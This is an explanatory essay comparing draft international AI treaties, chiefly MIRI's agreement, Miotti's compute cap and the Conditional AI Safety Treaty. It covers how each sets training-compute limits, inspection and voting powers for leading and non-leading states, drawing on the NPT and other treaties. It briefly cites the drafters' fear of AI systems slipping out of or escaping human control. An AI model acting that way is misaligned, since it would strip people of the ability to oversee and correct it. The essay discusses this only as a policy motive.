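# Uniform and tiered obligations for leading and non-leading states in AI treaty proposals

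## The nuclear treaty's two classes of members and what AI drafts would limit

Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have published several drafts of an international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most would cap the computing used to train an AI model or put the largest training projects under outside supervision. The drafters fear that AI systems could slip out of human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and that no government can prevent this alone. Any such treaty must either give every member state the same duties or sort states into classes with different duties, as the nuclear treaty of 1968 did.

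The choice is awkward because AI development is concentrated in so few countries. In mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. American or Chinese developers made 30 of them, Mistral in France made two, and Saudi Aramco made one. The leading states are those whose territory or companies hold the chips and developers behind the most capable models, at present the United States and China. Every other state is non-leading, even if it hosts data centres or makes parts for the chip industry.

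*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets out a draft agreement. A non-leading state that signed it might have one commercial data centre, a few university computing clusters and no company near the frontier. It would still promise not to develop superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and to ban training runs above a set size on its territory. Within 120 days, it would also have to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips in the country, move it to a facility open to inspectors, and register it.

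The United States and China would accept the same limits as the third signatory, in the same words, but they would also hold powers that it would lack. Their two governments would form the council that runs the agreement, and each would have a veto. A medium-sized training run in any of the three countries could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing. The limits are a uniform obligation, which is worded identically for every party, meaning every state that has joined the agreement and is bound by it. A tiered obligation differs between classes of parties.

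Four other proposals recur alongside the MIRI draft, which dates from November 2025:

- In the treaty text by Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, every party would ban AI systems above a fixed amount of training computation until an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build them safely.
- A single international facility would have a monopoly on advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else, under the plan that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, put forward a month earlier.
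- Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which public AI safety institutes would help audit every model above one threshold and states would pause any that pose an unacceptable risk.
- For ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposed three layers: binding rules for extreme risks only, voluntary technical cooperation, and national discretion over the rest.

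### Training compute and its units

Developers train a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the total arithmetic for the whole run is the model's training compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures how many operations a machine can perform each second.

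Drafters even count computing operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total in the developer's format, presumably so that nobody can avoid a limit by changing the number format.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a treaty bans a training run or requires the developer to report it and wait for approval. The MIRI draft lets anyone train freely below 10²² FLOP, requires a prior report and the two inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans runs above 10²⁴. It also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The largest run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or five hundred times the proposed cap.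 Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The work happens on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Because their designs vary, the MIRI draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's.

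Scher and colleagues based the 16-chip limit on a calculation of computing time. Running at half their peak rate in a faster 8-bit format, 16 H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the supervised range, but it would take a long time to reach the banned range. On the same assumptions, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, an Anthropic and Amazon site with the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 minutes.

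### Why the limits fall on computing

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict a model's capabilities with confidence before it exists, and testing them afterwards is unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues describe such evaluations as an immature science in which changing the prompt can significantly change the result.

Testing a model after training may also be too late. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on a handful. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which anyone can copy, so one government could hardly prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If states waited for a dangerous capability to appear, they would have to police small machines in every country, whereas a limit on training would apply to a few very large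 sites.

Those sites are also easier to find than an algorithm or a dataset. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist writing in Asterisk, thinks computing power is the most likely AI counterpart to enriched uranium and plutonium, the scarce materials that governments restrict to control nuclear weapons.

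All of this depends on training compute being related to capability, and the two do track each other. When Epoch AI estimated models' known training compute from their test scores alone, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, a small error given that compute varied about fiftyfold across the models. However, the check covered only a handful of models, and Epoch AI would not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which do much of their computing after training.

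The link also weakens with time. For Barnett, a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and anything a developer can train below the threshold stays harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years at the low rate and a little over one year at the high rate. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

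Training-compute thresholds can also miss capability gained by using more compute to run a finished model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of rules for AI in use, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that compensates with longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Every existing threshold in that survey counts only training compute. *Beyond Training* still treats thresholds as a useful first screen, as do Scholefield and colleagues. Stauffacher would consider demonstrated capability alongside compute, and Miotti would ban human-level AI however little compute it took.

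Drafters thus agree that any threshold will need revision, but the direction depends on its purpose. Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold will catch more models as training runs grow, so a regulator who wants to cover only the leading few has to raise it. Miotti expects that a regulator who wants to keep a given level of danger out of reach will have to lower it as algorithms improve. The direction may matter more to a non-leading state than the initial figure, since a rising threshold would continue to exempt it, while a falling one would eventually cover its laboratories.

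### The two classes in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The drafters borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and now has 191 members. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on it, Miotti's text incorporates some of its principles, and Stauffacher takes from it the idea that states accept limits in exchange for technology.

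The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test. The date was eighteen months past when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by anything it did later. India exploded a device in 1974 but could still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. This rule is status-based because it assigns duties according to a state's class. An activity-based rule, such as one triggered by a training run above a certain size, applies wherever the activity takes place.

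The treaty's two classes of members make different promises. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Article I does not require them to give up their own warheads or stop making more. Under Article II, the other parties agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

Article III also requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. The article bars every party, in either class, from supplying nuclear material for peaceful purposes to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

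In exchange, Article IV affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can help others develop it to do so, with attention to the needs of developing regions. In Article VI, each party promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. Whether the nuclear-weapon states have honoured either promise has long been disputed.

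The parallel with AI has limits. Scher and colleagues observe that the NPT contains a weapon that already existed, whereas their draft is meant to stop superintelligence from being built. If the privileged class were the states that had built superintelligence by a cut-off date, it would be empty, but if it were the states that had carried out large training runs by then, it would include much the same countries as Epoch AI's list. Robichaud also notes that inspectors know what a safe civilian reactor looks like, while there is no such agreement about which AI activities are unsafe.

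### Limits, monitoring, decisions and compensation

A treaty has at least four parts that can each be uniform or tiered, so calling the whole treaty one or the other leaves out a good deal. Limits are what a party may not do. Monitoring covers what it must declare and whom it must let in. Decision power is the right to vote, to veto and to change the treaty's numbers. Compensation is what a party receives for accepting the other three.

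| | NPT | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Tiered: only non-nuclear-weapon states renounce the weapon | Uniform: every party bans the same training runs |
| Monitoring | Tiered: only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept inspection | Uniform in what parties must open, tiered in who approves runs |
| Decision power | Tiered: an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state and of every member of the IAEA's board | Tiered: a council of the United States and China, each with a veto |
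| Compensation | A right to peaceful technology for all, with help aimed especially at non-nuclear-weapon states | Only parties may own or operate AI chips that need supervision |

The MIRI draft uses tiered authority, in which all parties are under the same limits but only some can inspect, vote or veto. A treaty could instead set different limits for different classes and give each party one vote. Compensation can also favour the weaker class. Under Article V of the NPT, for example, non-nuclear-weapon states were to share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at the lowest possible charge.

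Identical wording can also impose unequal burdens. Article VI of the NPT binds Ireland and the United States in the same terms, but Ireland has no warheads to negotiate away. A compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would similarly require American and Chinese companies to stop work they are doing now, but would not interrupt anything in a state with no frontier developer. The leading states would therefore give up more at the time of signing.

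The burden may later shift toward non-leading states. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their proposal would let parties keep using these models, but nobody could train a rival to them. The cap would therefore preserve a stock of models that came mostly from the leading states, and a latecomer would forgo its chance to catch up, possibly for decades. That state would lose less if it could download the models, many of which developers have openly released, than if it had to rent access from abroad.

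The level of the threshold also matters. Stauffacher sets it at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and argues that such a high and narrow limit would not meaningfully constrain any country's development. This is plausible for training, since even the lower figure is a fifth of the largest run Epoch AI has recorded. The MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold, however, would cover university laboratories, and Stauffacher notes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator to carry out such a rule.

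## Drafts that set one compute limit for every party

The MIRI draft applies its training bans to "each Party" and names no country in them. A government that joined could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or let any company, university or ministry in its jurisdiction do so. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's internal numbers. This includes fine-tuning a finished model and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties are to assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, regardless of what it was actually doing.

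*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave every party one vote in a yearly conference. By November 2025 the American and Chinese council had replaced that conference, but the ban on superintelligence still applied to each party in nearly the same words. MIRI now presents the text as an agreement between those two countries that others join later, so most states would accept compute limits that two governments had already set.

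### What the MIRI draft bans, supervises and exempts

Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must give the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, the complete training code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of the total compute. The staff also approve in advance any small changes the developer may make during the run. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the staff can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it shows worrying capabilities. These requirements are the same for every party and apply to universities as well as companies.

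Models that predate the agreement have a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using models that developers have already released openly, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. As worded, the 10²³ ceiling applies to a single run, so negotiators would still have to settle whether ten runs on the same model count as one.

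The Technical Body may also authorise exceptions. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and allows anything else that the body's director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes it. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or it can make approval the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any party could formally benefit, but permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP helps only states with enough chips to do so.

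### Why the ban is so low

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Two openly released models already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP: DeepSeek's R1, from China, took about 4 × 10²⁴ to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

MIRI proposes such a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train superintelligence. Developers can use "scaling laws" to predict from the amount of compute how well a model will do at a task such as guessing the next word of a text. But these laws do not predict what the model will be able to do in the world, and they hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI therefore calls even 10²⁴ a gamble. It also expected any such agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and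 by then better algorithms would allow a training run of that size to produce a more capable model.

A higher cap would be easier to police, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000, but MIRI gave that little weight. It hopes that the dangerous level is above the best existing models. Because it cannot tell how far above, it recommends keeping new models less capable than those, though not to hold AI at today's level for its own sake. For a state that wants to catch up, the low ceiling is a safety margin, and better evidence could in principle justify raising it.

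The limits have to cover states with no frontier developer because a partial halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents for limits set below the current maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Both treaties were harder on the leaders than the MIRI draft would be, because they cut existing stocks. The naval treaty also set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of capital ship for every five allowed to Britain or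 the United States. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which they also cite, is closer to the MIRI draft. It limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons but let both countries keep the larger warheads they already had.

### Miotti's cap and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Miotti starts with the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for every party and a much wider regulated range, which begins at 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a model in that range must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits.

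The two texts treat existing models differently. Miotti's ban covers development, possession, transfer and use, for both civilian and military purposes, and makes no exception for older models. GPT-4 was about twenty times over the cap when the text appeared in 2023, so a government that ratified the text would have had to ban GPT-4 and any successor.

Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Two states with no frontier developer could therefore bring it into force, and until others joined, it would restrict only their own laboratories and users. The companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), pairs the cap with a multinational consortium, which Scholefield and colleagues interpret as a laboratory that could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

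Miotti expected the ceiling to fall as algorithms improved, but later proposals have mostly set it higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the level at which four of them ban training outright. Scher and colleagues set the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵. The physicist Anthony Aguirre chose 10²⁷, as did Miotti and three co-authors in the later *A Narrow Path*. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, even though the people proposing them share much the same fear. For a non-leading state, the limit chosen matters more than whether the wording is uniform.

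*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, by the Dutch-founded nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, originally proposed that states' commitments should take effect only once AI came too close to escaping human control. The treaty has no fixed ban and was modelled on the "if-then commitment", a promise that a developer or government must keep if tests find a specified dangerous capability.

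In the fuller version, Scholefield and colleagues let the public AI safety institutes set the audit threshold. The institutes would examine each model above that threshold at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings. If they were not convinced that the risk was acceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the model's development. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

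Unlike several of the proposals they reviewed, Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt an international research institute. A joint laboratory would face the same audits as a private company and would have to stop at the same point. This makes the limits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty more uniform than those in the MIRI draft, whose exceptions could let some developers exceed the ceiling. The treaty would still depend on the leading states, since its drafters consider it effective only if both the United States and China join.

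### A threshold for the frontier only

Stauffacher would set the threshold much higher, at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and would cover only models that have also demonstrated capability well beyond the previous state of the art. The compute threshold is 10 to 100 times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Stauffacher intends it to cover only the most advanced frontier models, not the broader range of general-purpose models.

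The rule is based on the principle that "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". The same duties would apply to American, Chinese, European and openly released models, and Stauffacher thinks rivals could negotiate over those duties for that reason. Unlike the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, the rule has no cut-off date. If a country's developers first built a covered model in 2035, the country would come under the rule then, and no country would be exempt for having built one earlier.

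Stauffacher bases the design on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinate national financial regulators, agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. The standards require these banks to hold extra capital, accept tighter supervision and plan for their own orderly failure. States kept regulating their other banks as they saw fit. Regulators identify the banks subject to the shared standards partly by size and partly by judging how complex, interconnected and hard to replace they are. For AI, Stauffacher would replace size with training compute and the regulators' judgement with demonstrated capability.

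The banking analogy suits a rule that adds duties. A bank that grows into the top tier must hold more capital and face closer scrutiny, but it may keep growing, and a country with no such bank remains free to have one. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would remove that freedom, so the banking precedent does not support the MIRI draft. Stauffacher is more exact about which models the binding rules would cover than about what their developers would have to do. If the duty turned out to be a ban, the precedent would not fit the ICT4Peace proposal either.

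The capability test has problems too. Like any test of a finished model, it comes too late to stop a dangerous training run. It also covers only models well beyond the state of the art. Read literally, it would bind the first developer to leap ahead but not a rival that built an equally capable and equally dangerous model a year later. Stauffacher could fix this second problem by measuring capability against a fixed standard.

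The compute figure also becomes outdated. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they had reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, when Stauffacher's paper appeared. The lower end of the range would then already cover models well behind the leading ones. Stauffacher does call for periodic reviews of the figure.

### Three states under the same limits

How much each limit constrains a state depends on how many chips the state has. Suppose that a state uses all its chips for one training run, and that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic. The time needed to reach the threshold is the threshold divided by the chips' combined speed. Together, 1,000 chips perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

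| Chips in the state (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

A compute threshold limits a state in practice only if the state could otherwise cross it in a reasonable time. MIRI describes a 730-day training run as unprecedentedly long, so one year is a generous maximum for a run. Within a year, a state would need about 32 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,200 to reach 10²⁶, and 32,000 to reach 10²⁷.

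The 10²⁴ ban in the MIRI draft and in Miotti's treaty would therefore bind both the state with 100,000 chips and the state with 1,000. It would have little effect on the state with 16, although under the MIRI draft that state would need approval for any run that used all its chips for more than about a week. Stauffacher's threshold would bind only the state with 100,000 chips, because the other two could train continuously for a year and remain far below it.

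These times are optimistic, because large clusters lose time to breakdowns and to communication between chips, and a country's chips usually belong to many owners who would not pool them. But a state can buy more chips. At 2025 prices, the 32 chips that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP cost about a million dollars, which most governments could afford. Renting chips in another country that had joined would not help a state get around the limit, because the host would have to enforce the same one. Developers would likewise gain nothing by moving from one party to another, which is a practical advantage of uniform limits.

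Developers in some non-leading states have already trained models above the lower ceiling. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes models from France and Saudi Arabia. Switzerland has Apertus, a fully open model from two public universities, which Stauffacher presents as an example of what one country's investment can offer to all. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, Switzerland could keep Apertus but could not train a replacement of the same size without an exception. Under Stauffacher's threshold, it could use about fifteen times as much compute before reaching even the lower figure.

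### What each side gives up

A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would end frontier training in the leading states, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also mean forgoing useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. AI companies could still use their chips to sell access to existing models, but they could no longer recover the cost of a new data centre by training a better model in it.

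The United States would give up more than China under a single limit. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attribute 1.12 million of them to China. A large lead in chips helps much less with training when nobody may run a big cluster for more than a few hours on one model. Scher and colleagues say that the agreement cedes the American lead. China would also give up frontier training, but it would no longer have to compete in a race in which it has far fewer chips.

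Most other states would give up the option to train above the limit, and how much they lose depends on how close they were to using it. A state with 16 chips would lose little that it could have done this decade, whereas one buying chips by the thousand would have to abandon training it had planned. Even then, some of the most useful work would remain legal. Stauffacher argues that adapting open models to a country's languages, laws, farming and health care brings most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. The MIRI draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP for such an adaptation but require approval above 10²². A state with 1,000 chips could use the whole allowance in 28 hours, and one with 16 chips in about 72 days.

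A high threshold has largely the opposite effect. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped no model in Epoch AI's mid-2025 records, so the leading states would give up only larger future runs. At 10²⁶, they would already have had to stop runs the size of Grok 4's. Non-leading states would give up almost no training of their own at either level, but they would be less protected than under a low cap. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon, a threshold at 10²⁶ would not prevent its training, and the harm would not stay in the country that trained it. A government that fears advanced AI more than it hopes to build it could reasonably prefer the low cap, even though that cap would formally restrict it more.

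### Whether a uniform cap freezes the ranking

The MIRI draft would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage because it lets them keep models that nobody else could then match. Without a treaty, a latecomer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could still make up Grok 4's 500-fold advantage in training compute through better algorithms, in under six years even at the low estimate of threefold progress a year. The draft's limits on research would prevent this, so the gap would remain for as long as the agreement worked.

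Open models weaken this conclusion. R1 and gpt-oss-120B were trained with four or five times the compute that the cap allows, so a government would often do better to download one of them than to train its own. The cap also limits further training, so a state with 100,000 chips could do no more to an old model in a single run than a state with 1,000. A low cap would therefore leave many countries with roughly the same tools, except for the best closed models, which matter most for the ranking and whose owners could withdraw access at any time.

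Under an equal limit on training, states with more chips would also keep an advantage in using existing models. The MIRI draft restricts training but lets parties run existing models in monitored data centres. A state with more chips could run more copies of a model, or let each copy reason for longer, which can itself raise capability.

Miotti's ban on possession and use deals with the problem directly, because leading states would also have to give up their models. It would remove their advantage by taking the same models from everyone, including hospitals and ministries in non-leading states that had come to depend on them. The ban would also be very hard to enforce, because anyone can easily copy a finished model.

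The Conditional AI Safety Treaty could even narrow the gap between leading and non-leading states. Its pause applies to individual models that auditors judge too dangerous, and the first such model would most likely come from a leading state. Its developer would have to stop while others continued towards the same threshold. This works only if auditors can recognise the danger, which is doubtful while evaluations are so immature, and leading states could keep pulling ahead until the auditors did.

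A hard cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would have a similar effect for states with enough chips to reach it, because latecomers could catch up while the leaders stayed at the cap. Few states could reach it, however. A state with 1,000 chips would need 32 years to perform that much computation.

The low cap looks better for most countries when compared with having no treaty, which is the fairest comparison. A state with 1,000 chips could train a model of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, roughly a sixteenth of Grok 4's compute. With the frontier growing fivefold a year, that state would be about 80 times behind a year later unless it bought chips at the same pace. The cap would keep that gap from widening. The few states that were gaining on the leaders would lose ground, and a drafter who wants them to sign has to offer something in exchange for the models they would not be allowed to build.

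## Drafts that sort states into classes

A latecomer might ask for a higher limit than the leading states have, or for a later deadline. The leading states might ask to keep training large models while all other states stop. If the treaty granted any of these requests, the limits themselves would be tiered, and the treaty would need a rule for assigning each state to a class.

Tiers can place either lighter or heavier obligations on leading states. The NPT puts the lightest limits on the strongest states, while the ozone and climate treaties gave rich countries the earliest and heaviest duties. A government will try to get into a class that brings privileges and stay out of one that brings burdens, so the same sorting rule can encourage opposite kinds of cheating.

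### Fixed dates and named lists

The NPT's cut-off date permanently sorts states into classes, and it had already passed when governments began to sign. A future date would start a race to qualify. Suppose an AI treaty let a state keep training large models if one of its developers completed a 10²⁵ FLOP run by the end of the following year. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could finish such a run in about four months. The chips would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices. Dozens of governments could afford that, so the treaty would cause training runs its drafters wanted to prevent.

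A past date would avoid the race but produce an odd upper class. If the test were having trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model by mid-2025, the upper class would include France and Saudi Arabia alongside the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's list. Saudi Arabia would qualify through a single model from its oil company, while a country whose developers reached the threshold a few months late would stay in the lower class permanently. Governments could also dispute who had qualified, because outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute or rely on the developer's own figure, whereas seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from across the world.

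A named list avoids such arguments by settling them in the negotiations. The UN climate convention of 1992 lists its industrialised parties in an annex, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for those countries. Parties can add a country to the annex only with its consent, so a country that grew rich could stay off it indefinitely. South Korea did so even after it joined the OECD, the group of rich economies that made up most of the original list. China was not on the list either, and it became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide about a decade after Kyoto. Before Kyoto, the US Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign an agreement that set new limits for the listed countries and none for developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

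The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a capital ship limit for each country by name. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japanese negotiators had wanted 70% of the American figure but had to settle for 60%, and no clause raised a country's share as its industry grew. The naval powers went on competing in heavy cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

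An AI treaty could copy the naval treaty by giving each named state a quota of chips or training compute. These quotas would become outdated much sooner than the naval ones did, because frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. A state that outgrew its quota could ask for an amendment, but developing something the treaty did not count, such as more efficient algorithms, might be quicker.

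### The American chip ranking of January 2025

The United States unilaterally tried a named list of countries for AI. In the last full week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could in practice buy none.

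All other countries were in the middle group. Each could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, and data-centre companies that met American security standards could bring in more. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance but stayed in the middle group. The ceiling was not especially low, since a country that pooled all 50,000 chips could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days.

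Middle-group governments objected anyway. The group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, although the EU is a single market, and the European Commission expressed concern on the day of the announcement. Poland's government also protested, though Poland almost certainly had far fewer than 50,000 such chips. Switzerland, Israel and India were in the same group as countries with which the United States had much cooler relations.

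On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, partly because the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That same week, Trump announced large data-centre deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group. Both gained more by bargaining directly with Washington than the rule would have offered them.

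None of these countries had agreed to the ranking, so a negotiated list might have lasted longer. But a treaty that ranked states by name would probably draw the same complaint from countries that the ranking hardly constrained.

### Measured quantities

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, let a developing country delay its deadlines by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year. A country that went above this threshold could lose the delay, so low consumers had a reason to stay below it. The country also had to be on the parties' list of developing countries, which still includes South Korea and Singapore.

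For AI, the obvious quantity is the number of advanced chips in a country, but counting them per person would give strange results. China has 1.12 million frontier AI chips, or about 0.8 per 1,000 people. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts of data-centre power with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A Gulf state with ten million people and one 200-megawatt data centre would therefore have about 20 chips per 1,000 people, 25 times China's figure.

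Classifying states by the total number of chips in the country would reflect the risk more closely, since the risk depends on how large a training run someone could carry out. States would change class automatically as they bought or retired chips. But a government just below the threshold would have a reason to stop buying chips and rent capacity abroad, while one that wanted the higher class's privileges would have a reason to buy chips it did not need. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a chip counts towards the country where it is located or the country of the company that owns it, which would determine the class of some states.

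### Tests of capability and of regulation

A capability test would classify a state by what its developers can do. The MIRI draft uses a loose version for its council, which starts with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later admit other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". A state would join by demonstrating such power, which is awkward in a treaty meant to restrain AI development. If the higher class carried extra duties instead of a council seat, developers would have a reason to hide what their models could do.

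Military programmes would be even harder to test. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that cyber weapons get nearly all their value from secrecy. A digital arsenal loses much of its value once a rival has an inventory of it, whereas inspectors can count a state's shells without making them less useful.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes judging countries by how they regulate AI rather than by their technology. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether each country enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. A country that failed could pass stricter laws, hire inspectors and ask for a new assessment.

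The threat would work quickly because chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. It would also affect few other users. Belfield and co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield acknowledges that exclusion would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into doing more with less compute. When the paper appeared in September 2024, smuggling seemed limited, and Belfield thought self-sufficiency in chips was years away. Efficiency research has since become harder to dismiss, as DeepSeek trained R1 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute despite American export controls.

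The larger difficulty is who would judge the applications. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. China's rivals would then decide on Chinese applications for chips, and they would have reasons unrelated to safety to refuse. Belfield argues that China would still be better off than under export controls, which offer no way to regain access to chips. That is true only if Chinese officials believe that a good application could succeed.

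### Self-declaration and differentiated responsibilities

States can also classify themselves. Members of the World Trade Organization that declare themselves developing countries may claim easier terms. South Korea did not say until 2019 that it would stop seeking those terms in new negotiations. The Paris Agreement of 2015 went further and largely replaced the climate convention's two groups with national targets that each government sets for itself and updates every five years. Nearly every country joined, including China and, for some of the time, the United States, but the agreement does not ensure that the targets together are enough to meet its temperature goal.

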